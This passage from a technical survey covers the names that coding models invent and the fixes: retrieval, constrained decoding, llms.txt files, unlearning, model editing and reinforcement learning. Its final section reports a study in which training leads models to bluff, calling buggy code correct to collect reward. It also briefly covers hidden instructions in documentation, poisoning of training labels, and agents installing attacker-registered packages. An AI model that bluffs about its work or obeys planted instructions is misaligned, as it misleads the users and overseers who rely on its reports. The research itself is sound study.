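Jain and colleagues' retrieval system searches an index with an entry for every Amazon and Microsoft function they collected. The model first drafts the call, and the system uses that draft as the search query. Even if the model invents the function name, it often shares words with the real one. A standard search formula called BM25 ranks the entries by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The system then puts the best match at the top of the prompt as a comment, and the model writes the call again.

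Jain and colleagues tested which parts of a documentation page help StarCoder2-3B, a small open model. They always gave it the page for the right function.

| Added to the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Description in words | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
| Description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.14% |
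| Full page | 685 | 88.75% |

The list of arguments accounts for nearly all of the gain, partly because the scoring tests only whether the arguments fit. A description might matter more in a test that ran the code.

A real search doesn't always find the right page, so Jain and colleagues built one that returned the right page only half the time and used it for every call. GPT-4o's rate of valid calls rose from 38.58% to 47.94% on rare functions, but fell from 93.66% to 54.63% on common ones because the model often followed an irrelevant page instead of relying on what it had learned. Its average over all tasks fell from 66.40% to 51.45%.

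A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be the share of calls the model gets right without help, *g* the share with the right page and *w* the share with a wrong page. If the search finds the right page with probability *x*, documentation helps on average when

*xg* + (1 − *x*)*w* > *m*, or equivalently *x* > (*m* − *w*) / (*g* − *w*).

A wrong page does little harm when the function is rare, because the model would probably have failed anyway. Its unaided score, *m*, is then close to *w*, its score with a wrong page, so even a poor search is worth using. With a common function, *m* is close to *g*, its score with the right page, and the search has to find the right page almost every time. StarCoder2-3B needed the right page more than 80% of the time to match its unaided score on common functions.

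Better models raise *m*, so a search that helped an old model can hurt a new one. GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models that Jain and colleagues compared, lost the most on common functions. But a newer model may also be better at ignoring an irrelevant page, which would raise *w* and reduce the loss.

### Looking things up only when needed

Jain and colleagues' remedy is to let the model use its memory when its memory is good. Their system retrieves a page only if the function name in the draft is missing from the index, or if the model's confidence in the name is low. They measure confidence as

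*c* = the smallest *p*(*tᵢ*) among the tokens *tᵢ* that make up the function name,

and they retrieve when *c* is below 0.8. Taking the smallest value means that one doubtful token is enough to trigger a search. The measure leaves out the arguments because a model can be unsure about those for harmless reasons, such as a choice between several equally good values.

With the same unreliable search, GPT-4o now looked up 3.41% of the common functions and 50.56% of the rare ones. Its share of valid calls rose to 94.15% for common functions and 55.43% for rare ones, and its average rose to 74.60%.

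The index check looks up names as a gate does, but a missing name starts a search instead of blocking the reply. On its own, the check misses drafts that call the wrong real function or give the right one bad arguments. With StarCoder2-3B, the index check alone scored 35.96% on rare functions, compared with 46.07% when the system retrieved a page every time. The confidence threshold catches some of the drafts the index check misses. Jain and colleagues set the threshold by hand, but a model can also be trained to decide when to look something up.

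### MARIN and the structure of a project

Chen and colleagues found that listing valid functions in the prompt was not enough for a company's own code. Even with the list, the four models they tested hallucinated 44% of the calls to the Huawei project's functions. Their solution, MARIN, gives the model a better description of the project and then restricts what it can write.

In one example, a Java program that simulates characters has an object called `reaction` and needs to check whether a character will react. The right call is `reaction.willReact()`. Ordinary retrieval searched the project for similar code and found a snippet that didn't include that function's definition, so the model CodeLlama-7B invented `getReact()`.

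MARIN instead follows the `import` lines at the top of the file to the other files that the code depends on. It reduces each of these to a skeleton of class names, data fields and function signatures, and puts the skeletons in the prompt along with a list of the functions that are valid where the model is writing. While the model writes a function name, constrained decoding blocks any name that isn't on the list. It also stops the model from passing arguments to a function that takes none.

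Chen and colleagues tested six open models on 416 missing calls from 98 recent Java projects. For calls in the first half of a function, where the model has the least code to work from, the average hallucination rate was 69.7% without help, 55.9% with retrieval of similar snippets and 17.3% with MARIN. Turning off the constraint raised MARIN's rate by 11.5 points, so the prompt accounted for about 41 points of the 52-point reduction. MARIN was also faster than retrieval because it doesn't search a collection of snippets. It added about 0.02 seconds per call, compared with almost half a second for retrieval.

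The task suited MARIN in some ways, because Java programmers declare the type of each object, which makes it easy to list the valid functions, and the model had to fill in only one call. Python would be harder for the same reasons that limit type checkers there. But the result shows that using a project's own dependencies can be a better way to find the right page than searching for similar text.

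### Code for a particular version

Language models did poorly on early benchmarks for version-specific code. *VersiCode* covered 300 libraries and 2,207 versions, and GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on it than on standard tests, according to a summary in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). On the first version of *GitChameleon*, a set of 116 Python problems that each name a library version, GPT-4o solved 39.9% with ten attempts per problem. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) reports that documentation for the right version can improve results on a third benchmark, *LibEvolutionEval*.

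Newer models do far better. Cipollone and colleagues tested thirteen of them without tools, using tasks such as filling in a missing call, naming a function from its description and recalling its arguments. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on functions that were the same in every version and 86.1% on functions that had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%. Giving models time to reason raised their scores, but they still did worse on changed functions. Scores on changed functions were lowest for the most recent versions, and proximity to a model's training cutoff did not explain the decline. Less code exists for new versions, so the cause may be the same shortage of examples that Jain and colleagues measured.

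Adding a line with the required library version to the prompt changed some of the models' answers but didn't measurably increase the number they got right. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, raised scores on missing calls by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that documentation helps, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the description also reveals what the programmer wanted to do, which may be unclear from the code alone.

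The mistakes they analysed are a bigger problem for selective retrieval. When a strong model chose the wrong function, it often chose another real one from the same library, typically a familiar function that works in most versions. That function is in the index and the code may well run, so nothing triggers a search. Some of these calls may be harmless, since the benchmark accepts only the function that the original programmer used. For the rest, the library's history would be a better trigger. A tool could look up every function that has changed between versions, however confident the model is. It would need data like Cipollone and colleagues' records of which functions exist in which version.

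The inequality above implies that documentation for popular libraries can help current models less than it helped GPT-4o, and that a careless search can harm their output more. Current models still need documentation for private code, recent releases and rarely used functions.

### Agents that find their own documentation

A coding agent can search for documentation itself, often without going online, because an installed library usually comes with readable source code. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents use this material by giving eight models well-established libraries and a set of programming problems, but no internet access.

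When the prompt asked only that it use the library and write little code, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, never opened the library in 24% of attempts. It also never came across 36% of the library features that the experts' solutions used. It searched the files for names it already expected, so it missed features it didn't remember. Letting agents search for themselves therefore brings back the original problem of relying on the model's memory.

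Telling Luna to read the documentation made its programs simpler but not more correct. They passed 84.5% of tests, compared with 85.9% under the shorter prompt. Increasing Luna's reasoning effort from low to high raised the share of tests passed from 51.4% to 84.5%, and Luna read 15 library files instead of 2. But higher effort also gives a model more time to think, so the gain can't all be attributed to reading. In the main experiment, three smaller models passed about as many tests with no library (86.4%) as with the real one (85.4%). Orlanski and colleagues chose problems that an agent can solve without a library, so documentation could have a larger benefit for problems that require one.

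Records of real programming sessions suggest that agents seldom open reference pages. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, found 3,033 occasions in 557 sessions when an agent searched, read or changed documentation. Only 40 of these, or 1.3%, involved an API reference, and agents called a dedicated documentation tool 16 times. Most of the rest involved instructions for agents and the agents' own notes. After a failed test, build or command, an agent's first step was to read code in 31% of cases and documentation in 5.4%. Gao and Chen never saw an agent explicitly check its code against the documentation.

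The study covered files in the project's repository, so it missed web pages and comments inside source code. Agents may consult references more than it measured. The high share of code reading also fits with agents using source code as documentation because it is up to date.

### llms.txt files and documentation servers

Web pages are a poor format for agents because menus, advertising and scripts surround the useful text. To address this, Howard (2024) proposed the llms.txt file, a short guide to a website for language models, in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, and revised the proposal in August 2026. The file has a title and usually a short summary, followed by lists of links with notes on each page's contents. An agent reads the file, picks a link and fetches a plain-text version of that page. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish such files for their own developer documentation.

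An agent can send a query to a documentation server, which finds and returns the matching text. Howard lists a server that fetches and searches llms.txt files using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Some libraries include documentation for agents in the package itself instead of on a website. *How We Got LLMs to Recommend Our Open Source Library* (Burns, 2026) describes this approach for a library called c15t, though the evidence that it helps is still provisional.

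Many sites now publish llms.txt files. The API directory APIs.io requested one from the website of every provider in its catalogue on 1 November 2026, and 7,588 of the 26,886 sites that responded had one (*Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt*, 2026).

It is less clear whether anyone reads llms.txt files. Howard writes in *Changes* (2026) that coding agents use them reliably. The search-marketing company Ahrefs looked at 137,000 domains and found that 97% of their llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. Both claims can be true because most llms.txt files have nothing to do with programming. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files and found that 68% came from templates, with the website builder Wix alone responsible for 41%. More than a fifth contained no links, which defeats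 the purpose of the format.

Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* reports that the coding agent Claude Code fetched llms.txt files second most often among the AI tools Ahrefs could identify. AI bots never requested an llms.txt file that didn't exist, which suggests that they don't guess at addresses. Under the 2026 revision, they don't need to, because each page can link to its own plain-text version and to the llms.txt file that covers it.

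### When the page is wrong or the model misreads it

Documentation goes out of date, often because programmers and agents change the code first. Gao and Chen found that when agents' contributions to public projects changed code and documentation at different times, the code came first in 82.5% of cases. Documentation can also be incomplete for years. `torch.Size` had been part of PyTorch since its earliest releases, but according to Cipollone and colleagues it did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024. An llms.txt file adds another copy that can go out of date. Common Crawl found one that listed its crawler as blocked, although the site's access rules allowed it.

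Developers can make documentation less likely to go stale by generating it from the code, and agents can read the installed source instead. The source doesn't go stale, but it's harder to understand. For example, an agent would have to follow Camelot's code through several functions to discover that the default parser ignores `merge_pages`.

A page can also be accurate but describe the wrong version. A general web search isn't limited to the version a project uses, so a model may find a page for the latest release and write code that fails on an older one. Reading the version number from the project's files and searching only the matching documentation fixes this. Documentation inside the installed package avoids the problem because it comes with the code it describes.

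A model can write the wrong call even with the right information in its prompt, as Chen and colleagues found when they gave their four models a list of valid functions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a similar failure by Zencoder, a coding assistant that could have looked up the correct call on the web. Its task was to compute a mathematical function using PyTorch, or using SciPy if the PyTorch version was too old to include the function. A reasonable defence of documentation is that these are reading errors, which better models make less often, and that a type checker can catch many bad calls afterwards. But this defence still relies on a checker, so documentation reduces the need for one without replacing it.

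An agent may act on instructions in documentation written by strangers. Hidden instructions to models seem to be rare so far. Common Crawl searched for the most serious kind and found ten suspicious llms.txt files, but only four were genuine cases, all of them deliberate demonstrations or jokes. Honest mistakes may be the greater danger. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers found llms.txt files that pointed to unregistered packages or domains. The researchers published harmless test packages under some of those names, and coding agents installed them. An agent should therefore check an install command from a documentation page as it would check one it wrote itself, although a registry lookup will catch an unregistered package only until somebody registers the name.

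## Retraining the model so that it stops inventing names

A registry lookup or a documentation server protects only the people who set one up. Anyone who runs a downloaded open model without either still gets the package names it invents. Supporters of retraining want to change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, because every copy of the model includes them.

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on filters. A filter has to run on every reply, needs access to the registry and makes the user wait. If it rejects a name and the model tries again, the model may invent another. Filtering also leaves the model as likely as before to invent names.

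They also argue that waiting for better models won't solve the problem. They cite *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), which tested five recent models on the prompts from an earlier study of package hallucination. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same as for the best commercial models of 2024. Open models have improved a lot. They averaged 21.7% in 2024, and the rate for DeepSeek V3.2 is now 4.8%. The rates also depend on the prompts. All five models invented fewer names for real Stack Overflow questions than for questions written by a language model, and Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages on realistic tasks.

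### Early fine-tuning and its cost

Early evidence suggested that models can often tell when they have invented a package name. *We Have a Package for You!* (2024) tested whether four models could identify valid Python packages among names they had produced themselves, and three of the four were right more than 75% of the time. Training might get a model to use this ability while it writes code.

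The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of good answers. They collected answers from their earlier experiments, removed the invented names and retrained two models on the remaining 560,000 examples. The share of invented names fell from 16.14% to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, and from 26.28% to 10.27% for CodeLlama 7B.

DeepSeek's score on the HumanEval programming problems also fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. PackMonitor, by Liu and colleagues, tested the released models under its own settings and found a similar drop of 26.9 points for DeepSeek but a larger one for CodeLlama, from 18.3% to 4.3%. The retrained models also often failed to follow instructions about answer format. One likely reason is that the training examples paired requests or code with lists of packages, which gave the models no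 practice at writing programs.

### How Adaptive Unlearning works

Machine unlearning tries to remove something from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Researchers usually apply it to private or outdated data, where they know in advance what the model should forget. Nobody has a complete list of the names a model might invent, so Adaptive Unlearning, the method in *LLM Ghostbusters*, looks for them during training. It repeats five steps:

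1. The model writes several answers to each training prompt and lists the packages that its code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a snapshot of PyPI, a saved copy of the registry's list.
3. The program labels each token as part of a valid name, part of an invented name, or context, which covers everything else.
4. The model trains on the labelled answers several times, with a different loss for each label. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce.
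5. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it without changing the task or the libraries it requires.

The combined loss is

*L* = *λ*₁*L*(valid) + *λ*₂*L*(invented) + *λ*₃*L*(context),

where the *λ*s set the weight of each part. Spracklen and colleagues used 1 for valid names, 1.25 for invented names and 1 for context.

For valid names and context, the loss is the negative log-likelihood, here the sum of −log *p* over the tokens, where *p* is a token's probability. Reducing it makes those tokens more likely. For invented names, the method uses a loss called negative preference optimisation, which simplifies to

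log(1 + *r*^*β*).

Here *r* is the current model's probability for the invented name divided by the original model's, and *β* controls how strongly training suppresses the name. Reducing this loss makes the name less likely.

One prompt in the experiments asks for a web framework that supports WSGI and ASGI, two standards for connecting Python programs to web servers. The model might answer "Install uvicorn and asgi". The snapshot contains `uvicorn` but not `asgi`.

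| Part of the answer | Label | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| `uvicorn` | Valid name | −log *p* | The name becomes more likely |
| `asgi` | Invented name | log(1 + *r*^*β*) | The name becomes less likely |
| "Install", "and" | Context | −log *p* | The model keeps its usual wording |

Suppose also that `asgi` starts with a probability of 0.6 and that *β* is 1. At first *r* is 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Once training has cut the probability to 0.06, *r* is 0.1 and the loss is about 0.10. The pressure to reduce the probability further is proportional to *r* / (1 + *r*), which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.09. An older method, gradient ascent, trains the model to increase −log *p* for unwanted text. That value grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so training can keep lowering *p* until it damages the model's other abilities.

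In the actual run, the probabilities of the invented names `wsgi` and `asgi` fell towards zero, while those of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` rose from almost zero to nearly one. But `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it. Training on a registry lookup can make a model very likely to recommend a name that exists, even when the recommendation isn't useful.

The context loss was essential. An early version of the method left it out, and the model became much worse at coding and sometimes repeated itself without stopping. Training the model several times on the same answers before it wrote new ones also helped. The model still invented 13.8% of names with one pass, compared with 4.0% with 14. Rewording each prompt six times lowered the rate from more than 10% to 3.9%, but rewording it ten times lowered the rate only to 6.3%.

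### Results on twenty tasks

Spracklen and colleagues tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. They chose 20 training prompts for which the original models had named at least one valid and one invented package, so the starting rates of invented names are much higher than on typical requests. ChatGPT reworded each prompt twice to make 40 test prompts. After the model wrote code for a test prompt, the researchers asked it which packages the code required and which others would be useful, and looked up the names in its answers.

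| Method | Invented names, 7B | Coding average, 7B | Invented names, 16B | Coding average, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98% | 27.75% | 77.40% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.20% | 66.95% | 13.75% | 77.35% |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.56% | 68.57% | 6.13% | 73.17% |

The coding average covers HumanEval, MBPP and a stricter version of each. The smaller model's average rose because its HumanEval score went from 66.5% to 73.2%. Its score on the stricter MBPP fell by about three points, so the method probably doesn't improve coding in general. The larger model lost almost eight points on HumanEval. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for each token, which spreads the training signal thinly, but they didn't test this explanation.

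They call the method "surgical" and support this with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. For the smaller model, the divergence was 0.08 on code and 1.42 on questions about packages, a ratio of about 1 to 18. But it was 0.99 on general instructions, so the change reached well beyond package names. Gradient ascent changed the model much less overall and had a better ratio, about 1 to 49, but it left nearly three times as many invented names.

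It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from combining the losses. When the smaller model was trained only on valid names or only on invented names, it still invented about 12% of names, compared with 2.56% with the full method. However, the full method trained for longer and at five times the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, so these differences may account for some of the improvement.

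The test prompts were new wordings of the same 20 tasks, so the results show that the effect survives rewording but not that it carries over to new tasks. The results also come from counting names in answers to direct questions about packages, so they may overstate the effect on the `import` lines in a program. Both models are old, and Spracklen and colleagues could not afford to retrain a frontier model. Nobody has yet proved that the method would help a current model that already gets at least 95% of names right, or that it would do so without making the model worse at something else.

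### Editing a small part of the model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present BOUND in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*. The method changes only the parts of a model that most affect its choice between valid and invented names. They tested it on new tasks and directly on generated code.

To find those parts, BOUND takes prompts that often lead to invented names and calculates a risk score for each. The score is high when the model gives more probability to the first tokens of invented names than to those of valid ones. BOUND then estimates how strongly each weight matrix (a table of numbers in the model) affects the score. It does this by multiplying each weight by the rate at which the score changes with that weight, then averaging the absolute values of these products over the matrix.

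BOUND selects the five matrices with the highest averages and attaches an adapter to each. An adapter is a pair of much smaller matrices whose output is added to the original matrix's output. Training changes only the adapters. Like Adaptive Unlearning, BOUND uses one loss to make valid names more likely and another to make invented names less likely. A third loss keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to their original values on the task prompts and on prompts about valid packages.

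Liu, Zhao and colleagues edited three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 50 prompts at a time. Averaged over the models, the share of invented names changed as follows:

| Where the names appeared | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations for the 50 training prompts | 44.6% | 9.0% | 79.9% |
| Recommendations for new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% | 65.4% |
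| Install commands for new prompts | 33.4% | 22.0% | 34.0% |
| Imports in code for new prompts | 26.2% | 22.8% | 12.8% |

The effect carried over well to new tasks of the same kind, but barely to the code the model writes. A model can learn to give better answers about packages and still import invented ones. This is a serious weakness, because the main appeal of retraining is that the fix applies wherever the model is used. The edit did little damage, with HumanEval scores mostly changing by less than two points. The adapters are also small, averaging 731 kilobytes, compared with about 14 gigabytes for a fully retrained model.

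BOUND's tests also showed that a model can score well without being useful. After full fine-tuning on the same prompts, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 invented no names in their install commands, because they had almost stopped naming packages. Similarly, when the researchers removed BOUND's loss for valid names, the share of answers with at least one valid package fell from 82% to 15%. Spracklen and colleagues' main results give the share of names that were invented but not how many names the models still suggested. Without that number, it is harder to rule out that part of their gain came from the models naming fewer packages.

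### When the checker's verdict is wrong

Both methods need a checker that gives definite answers. Spracklen and colleagues list package registries, bibliographic databases, API specifications and formal proof systems as suitable sources. They exclude open-ended factual claims, because no automatic checker can label them reliably.

Adaptive Unlearning also needs to separate the wrong part of an answer from the rest, which is harder when an invented name shares tokens with a real one. If a model invents `camelot-pdf`, making all the tokens in that name less likely could also suppress the start of `camelot-py`. Such close matches are common. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 were one character away from a registered package.

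A false rejection does more lasting harm in training than in a filter, because it makes the model less likely to suggest the package to anyone. Such errors are easy to make. The first versions of Churilov's study relied on an old package list and counted some correct import names as invented packages. Of the 1,394 invented mentions they attributed to Claude Haiku 4.5, 189 were import names of real packages and another 51 referred to packages that already existed. Training on those labels would have taught the model to avoid correct answers.

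False acceptances create a security problem that Spracklen and colleagues call oracle poisoning (the "oracle" is the checker that supplies the labels). If an attacker registers `asgi` before the researchers take their snapshot, the lookup finds the name, the program labels it as valid, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. Nothing in the training process reveals the mistake, because the share of names missing from the registry still falls.

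A registry lookup can also accept a wrong name when there is no attack. According to *Names Can Hurt*, about half of 179 suspicious names suggested by local coding models were already on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which had been confused with `tabula-py`, so training on the lookup results would reinforce that mistake.

Spracklen and colleagues' answer to poisoning is to train on a snapshot audited for malicious packages. Training reinforces only the names that the model produces, so auditors can concentrate on those, which makes the audit more practical. But they have to decide whether each package is legitimate, which is much harder than checking whether it exists. BOUND has a simpler, partial safeguard. It counts a package as valid only if its first release came before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. This excludes packages that attackers register later, but it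 also excludes every legitimate new package and does nothing about older malicious ones.

### Retraining compared with filtering

*We Have a Package for You!* rejects simple registry filters because of slopsquatting. Retraining has the same weakness if the attacker registers the invented name before the registry snapshot is taken. It may be worse than a filter in that case, because once PyPI removes the malicious package, the next live lookup will be correct, but the model will keep recommending the name until someone retrains it. If the attacker registers the name after the model has been trained on a clean snapshot, retraining works better than a filter because the model has mostly stopped suggesting the name.

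Liu and colleagues argue against retraining and in favor of PackMonitor, which blocks unlisted names while the model writes. They say that clean training data is expensive and goes out of date, that changing the weights can damage other abilities, and that retraining never completely eliminates invented names. After Adaptive Unlearning, the two DeepSeek models still invented about 26 and 61 of every 1,000 names on the test prompts.

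Each group's objections apply best to an older version of the other's approach. Early fine-tuning did the worst damage to coding ability, and Adaptive Unlearning generates its own training data, although it still needs an up-to-date registry snapshot. PackMonitor avoids the retries and most of the delay of looking names up after the model has finished. For install commands, constraining the model to a good list of package names protects better than retraining. Retraining is more useful where no filter is running, provided that it also reduces invented names in the code.

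A developer who controls the model can use both retraining and a registry lookup. Suppose that the lookup accepts 1% of invented names because someone has registered them, roughly the share that Churilov found registered within six months. At the smaller DeepSeek model's original error rate of 21.23%, about 27 of every 10,000 names that pass the lookup would be invented. At the retrained model's rate of 2.56%, fewer than 3 would be. The real numbers could be higher, since attackers can choose to register the names that models repeat most often, but retraining would still leave fewer invented names for the lookup to wrongly accept.

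## Training the model to check before it answers

What a model learns from a registry snapshot goes out of date, so the fourth view is that a model should instead learn to look things up. Reading the signature of `read_pdf` works for both the current version of Camelot and the next one, and the same habit works for a private library that appears in no training data. On this view, training should teach the model to judge when its memory isn't good enough, to check, and to tell the user what the check found and what is still unchecked.

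An agent with a terminal can test any claim for which it can find a suitable command, whereas a check that runs outside the model tests only the claims its builder thought of. Orlanski and colleagues found that giving an agent documentation doesn't ensure that the agent will use it, so supporters of this approach want to train the model to decide to look. The drawback is that the user then depends on the model both to run the check and to report the result truthfully.

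### Learning from the results of running code

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the scores come from an automatic checker. Several of the experiments below use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same task with each other. For code, one training step goes like this:

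1. The model receives a programming task and writes several separate attempts, for example eight.
2. A sandbox runs each attempt against tests that the model hasn't seen.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The result is the attempt's advantage.
5. An update to the weights makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from drifting far from its starting point.

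If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Researchers trained models on the results of running code well before today's agents existed. *CodeRL* (2022), from Salesforce, gave a program −1 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and 1 if it passed them all. The tests ran only after the program was complete.

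For an agent, one attempt is a whole working session in which the model may search, read files, run tests and correct its code before it answers. The reward can still come at the end, and the update then applies to everything the model wrote during the session, including its decisions to look something up. OpenAI's system card for its April 2025 models o3 and o4-mini describes large-scale reinforcement learning on the reasoning the models write before they answer. The company's announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*, adds that this training covered tools and taught the models "to reason about when to use them".

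The five steps include no instruction to check. Suppose that in four of eight attempts the model reads the signature of `read_pdf` first, and all four pass. In the other four it relies on memory, and two pass. The average reward is 0.75, so each attempt with a lookup has an advantage of 0.25, while the attempts from memory have an average advantage of −0.25. The update makes lookups more likely. On a task that the model always gets right from memory, all eight attempts pass and the update makes lookups neither more nor less likely. If each lookup slightly reduces the reward, the update on such a task makes lookups less likely. Training can therefore teach a model when to check, provided that the rewards reflect the harm from mistakes and the effort of checking.

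### When a check is worth its cost

A simplified calculation shows how those costs affect the decision. It is an illustration, not a description of how any company trains its models. Let a right answer earn 1, let a wrong answer lose *c*, and let a check cost *k*. Let *p* be the chance that the model's memory is right, and assume for now that a check always gives the right answer. Answering from memory then earns

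*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

on average, while checking first earns 1 − *k*. Checking is better when

*k* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *c*).

The right-hand side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs, which is the lost reward of 1 plus the penalty *c*. For a model that is 95% sure and a check that costs 0.1, the results are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Memory earns | Checking earns | Better choice |
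|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Answer from memory |
| *c* = 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Check |

The model should check when *p* is below 1 − *k*/(1 + *c*), which is 0.90 without a penalty and 0.98 with a penalty of 4. In Cipollone and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 scored 92.3% on unchanged library functions and 86.1% on changed ones. With those scores as *p*, the model should look up only the changed functions when there is no penalty. With a penalty of 4, it should look up both kinds, unless it has good reason to be more confident than usual about a particular call.

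Sometimes no check is available, because the agent is offline or the tool is broken. The model can then guess or abstain, which means admitting that it doesn't know. If abstaining earns 0, it beats guessing only when

*p* < *c*/(1 + *c*).

In 1970, Chow derived a rule for when a recognition system should decline to answer. Under a rule of this kind, if a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining earns 0, the model should abstain when it is less than 80% sure. With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is zero, because any guess earns at least as much as abstaining. Ordinary pass-or-fail rewards have no such penalty, so they favour bluffing.

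Real checks can fail, for example when the agent opens documentation for the wrong version or writes a test that misses the bug. If the answer after a check is right with probability *g*, checking is better when *k* < (*g* − *p*)(1 + *c*). With *g* at 0.97 and a penalty *c* of 4, a model that is 95% sure gains only 0.1 from checking, which is equal to *k*. A model can therefore be better off ignoring a poor tool, as it can with a poor documentation search.

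Some real sessions give a rough idea of how much time mistakes take up. Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's report and the agent admitted that it had been wrong. Fixing the problem took a median of 5.6 minutes of recorded agent and tool time (12.7 minutes on average) and an average of 4.3 further messages from the user. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking, and every mistake that nobody noticed. They suggest that mistakes in an agent's reports take up much more time than looking up a signature, which takes seconds. A reward without penalties doesn't account for this difference.

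### What decides whether training teaches bluffing

The calculation gives the best policy for a set of rewards, but training may not find it. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied which policy training reaches when a checker can confirm one answer but not the other. Their models read a Python function and its specification, then replied CORRECT or BUGGY. A BUGGY reply had to include a counterexample, an input on which the function fails.

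One function was supposed to return a given term of an arithmetic progression, but it used *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. For the input (1, 5, 2) it returned 7 instead of 9, so a program could confirm that counterexample by running the function. Tests can't confirm a verdict of CORRECT in the same way, because the function might still fail on an untested input.

Half the functions were right, and half had a single fault like this one. The model earned *r* for a working counterexample, *b* for any reply of CORRECT and nothing for a counterexample that didn't work. Bottman and Oblomkov call a reply of CORRECT to a faulty function a bluff. It represents an ordinary problem in training on code, where a faulty program that passes the tests earns the full reward.

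Let *p* now be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. On a faulty function, a bluff earns *b* every time, while an attempt at a counterexample earns *pr* on average. This suggests that honesty should survive training when

*pr*/*b* > 1.

Before this training, the first code model produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a counterexample had to be about 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked CORRECT. Equal rewards would have favoured answering CORRECT on buggy code, even though the model could usually find the bug.

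Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles in which the model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given rules and support its answer. One used school mathematics with the option of replying "I don't know". A run counted as honest if, at the end, the model still gave the honest answer on at least 60% of the relevant items, and as collapsed if it did so on 20% or fewer. The table covers the two code models, the maths condition and the logic puzzles before any extra training. Its last two columns give the ratios closest to the threshold, one on each side, at which every run collapsed or every run stayed honest.

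| Task | *p* before training | All runs collapsed at *pr*/*b* of | All runs stayed honest at *pr*/*b* of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| School maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse in any of the seven conditions. The model also stayed honest in some runs with a ratio slightly below 1, because *p* rises during training. On the easier logic puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell sharply in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. By then, the share of valid attempts had risen from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the ratio above 1.

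To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the model's original success rate. The two rewards were worth the same at the start, but the lottery gave nothing extra for improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker stayed honest, while all nine with a lottery collapsed. The race in the title is between the model's attempts improving and its bluffs crowding them out. Similarly, an agent that is clumsy with tools at the start of training may stop checking before it has learned to check well.

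Including correct functions in training made it harder for the model to learn to report bugs. The right reply to a correct function is CORRECT, and learning to give that reply also makes the model more likely to give it for faulty functions. At a ratio of 1.25, both code models almost stopped reporting bugs and were still recovering when training ended. When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from one run, the model identified 92% of faulty functions after ten steps, compared with 26% when the correct ones were included. But after 30 steps it also called every correct function buggy.

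Rewarding bug reports too heavily had a similar effect. At a ratio of 2, the two code models still recognised 79% and 78% of correct functions after 100 steps, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, because the larger reward led them to report bugs in correct code.

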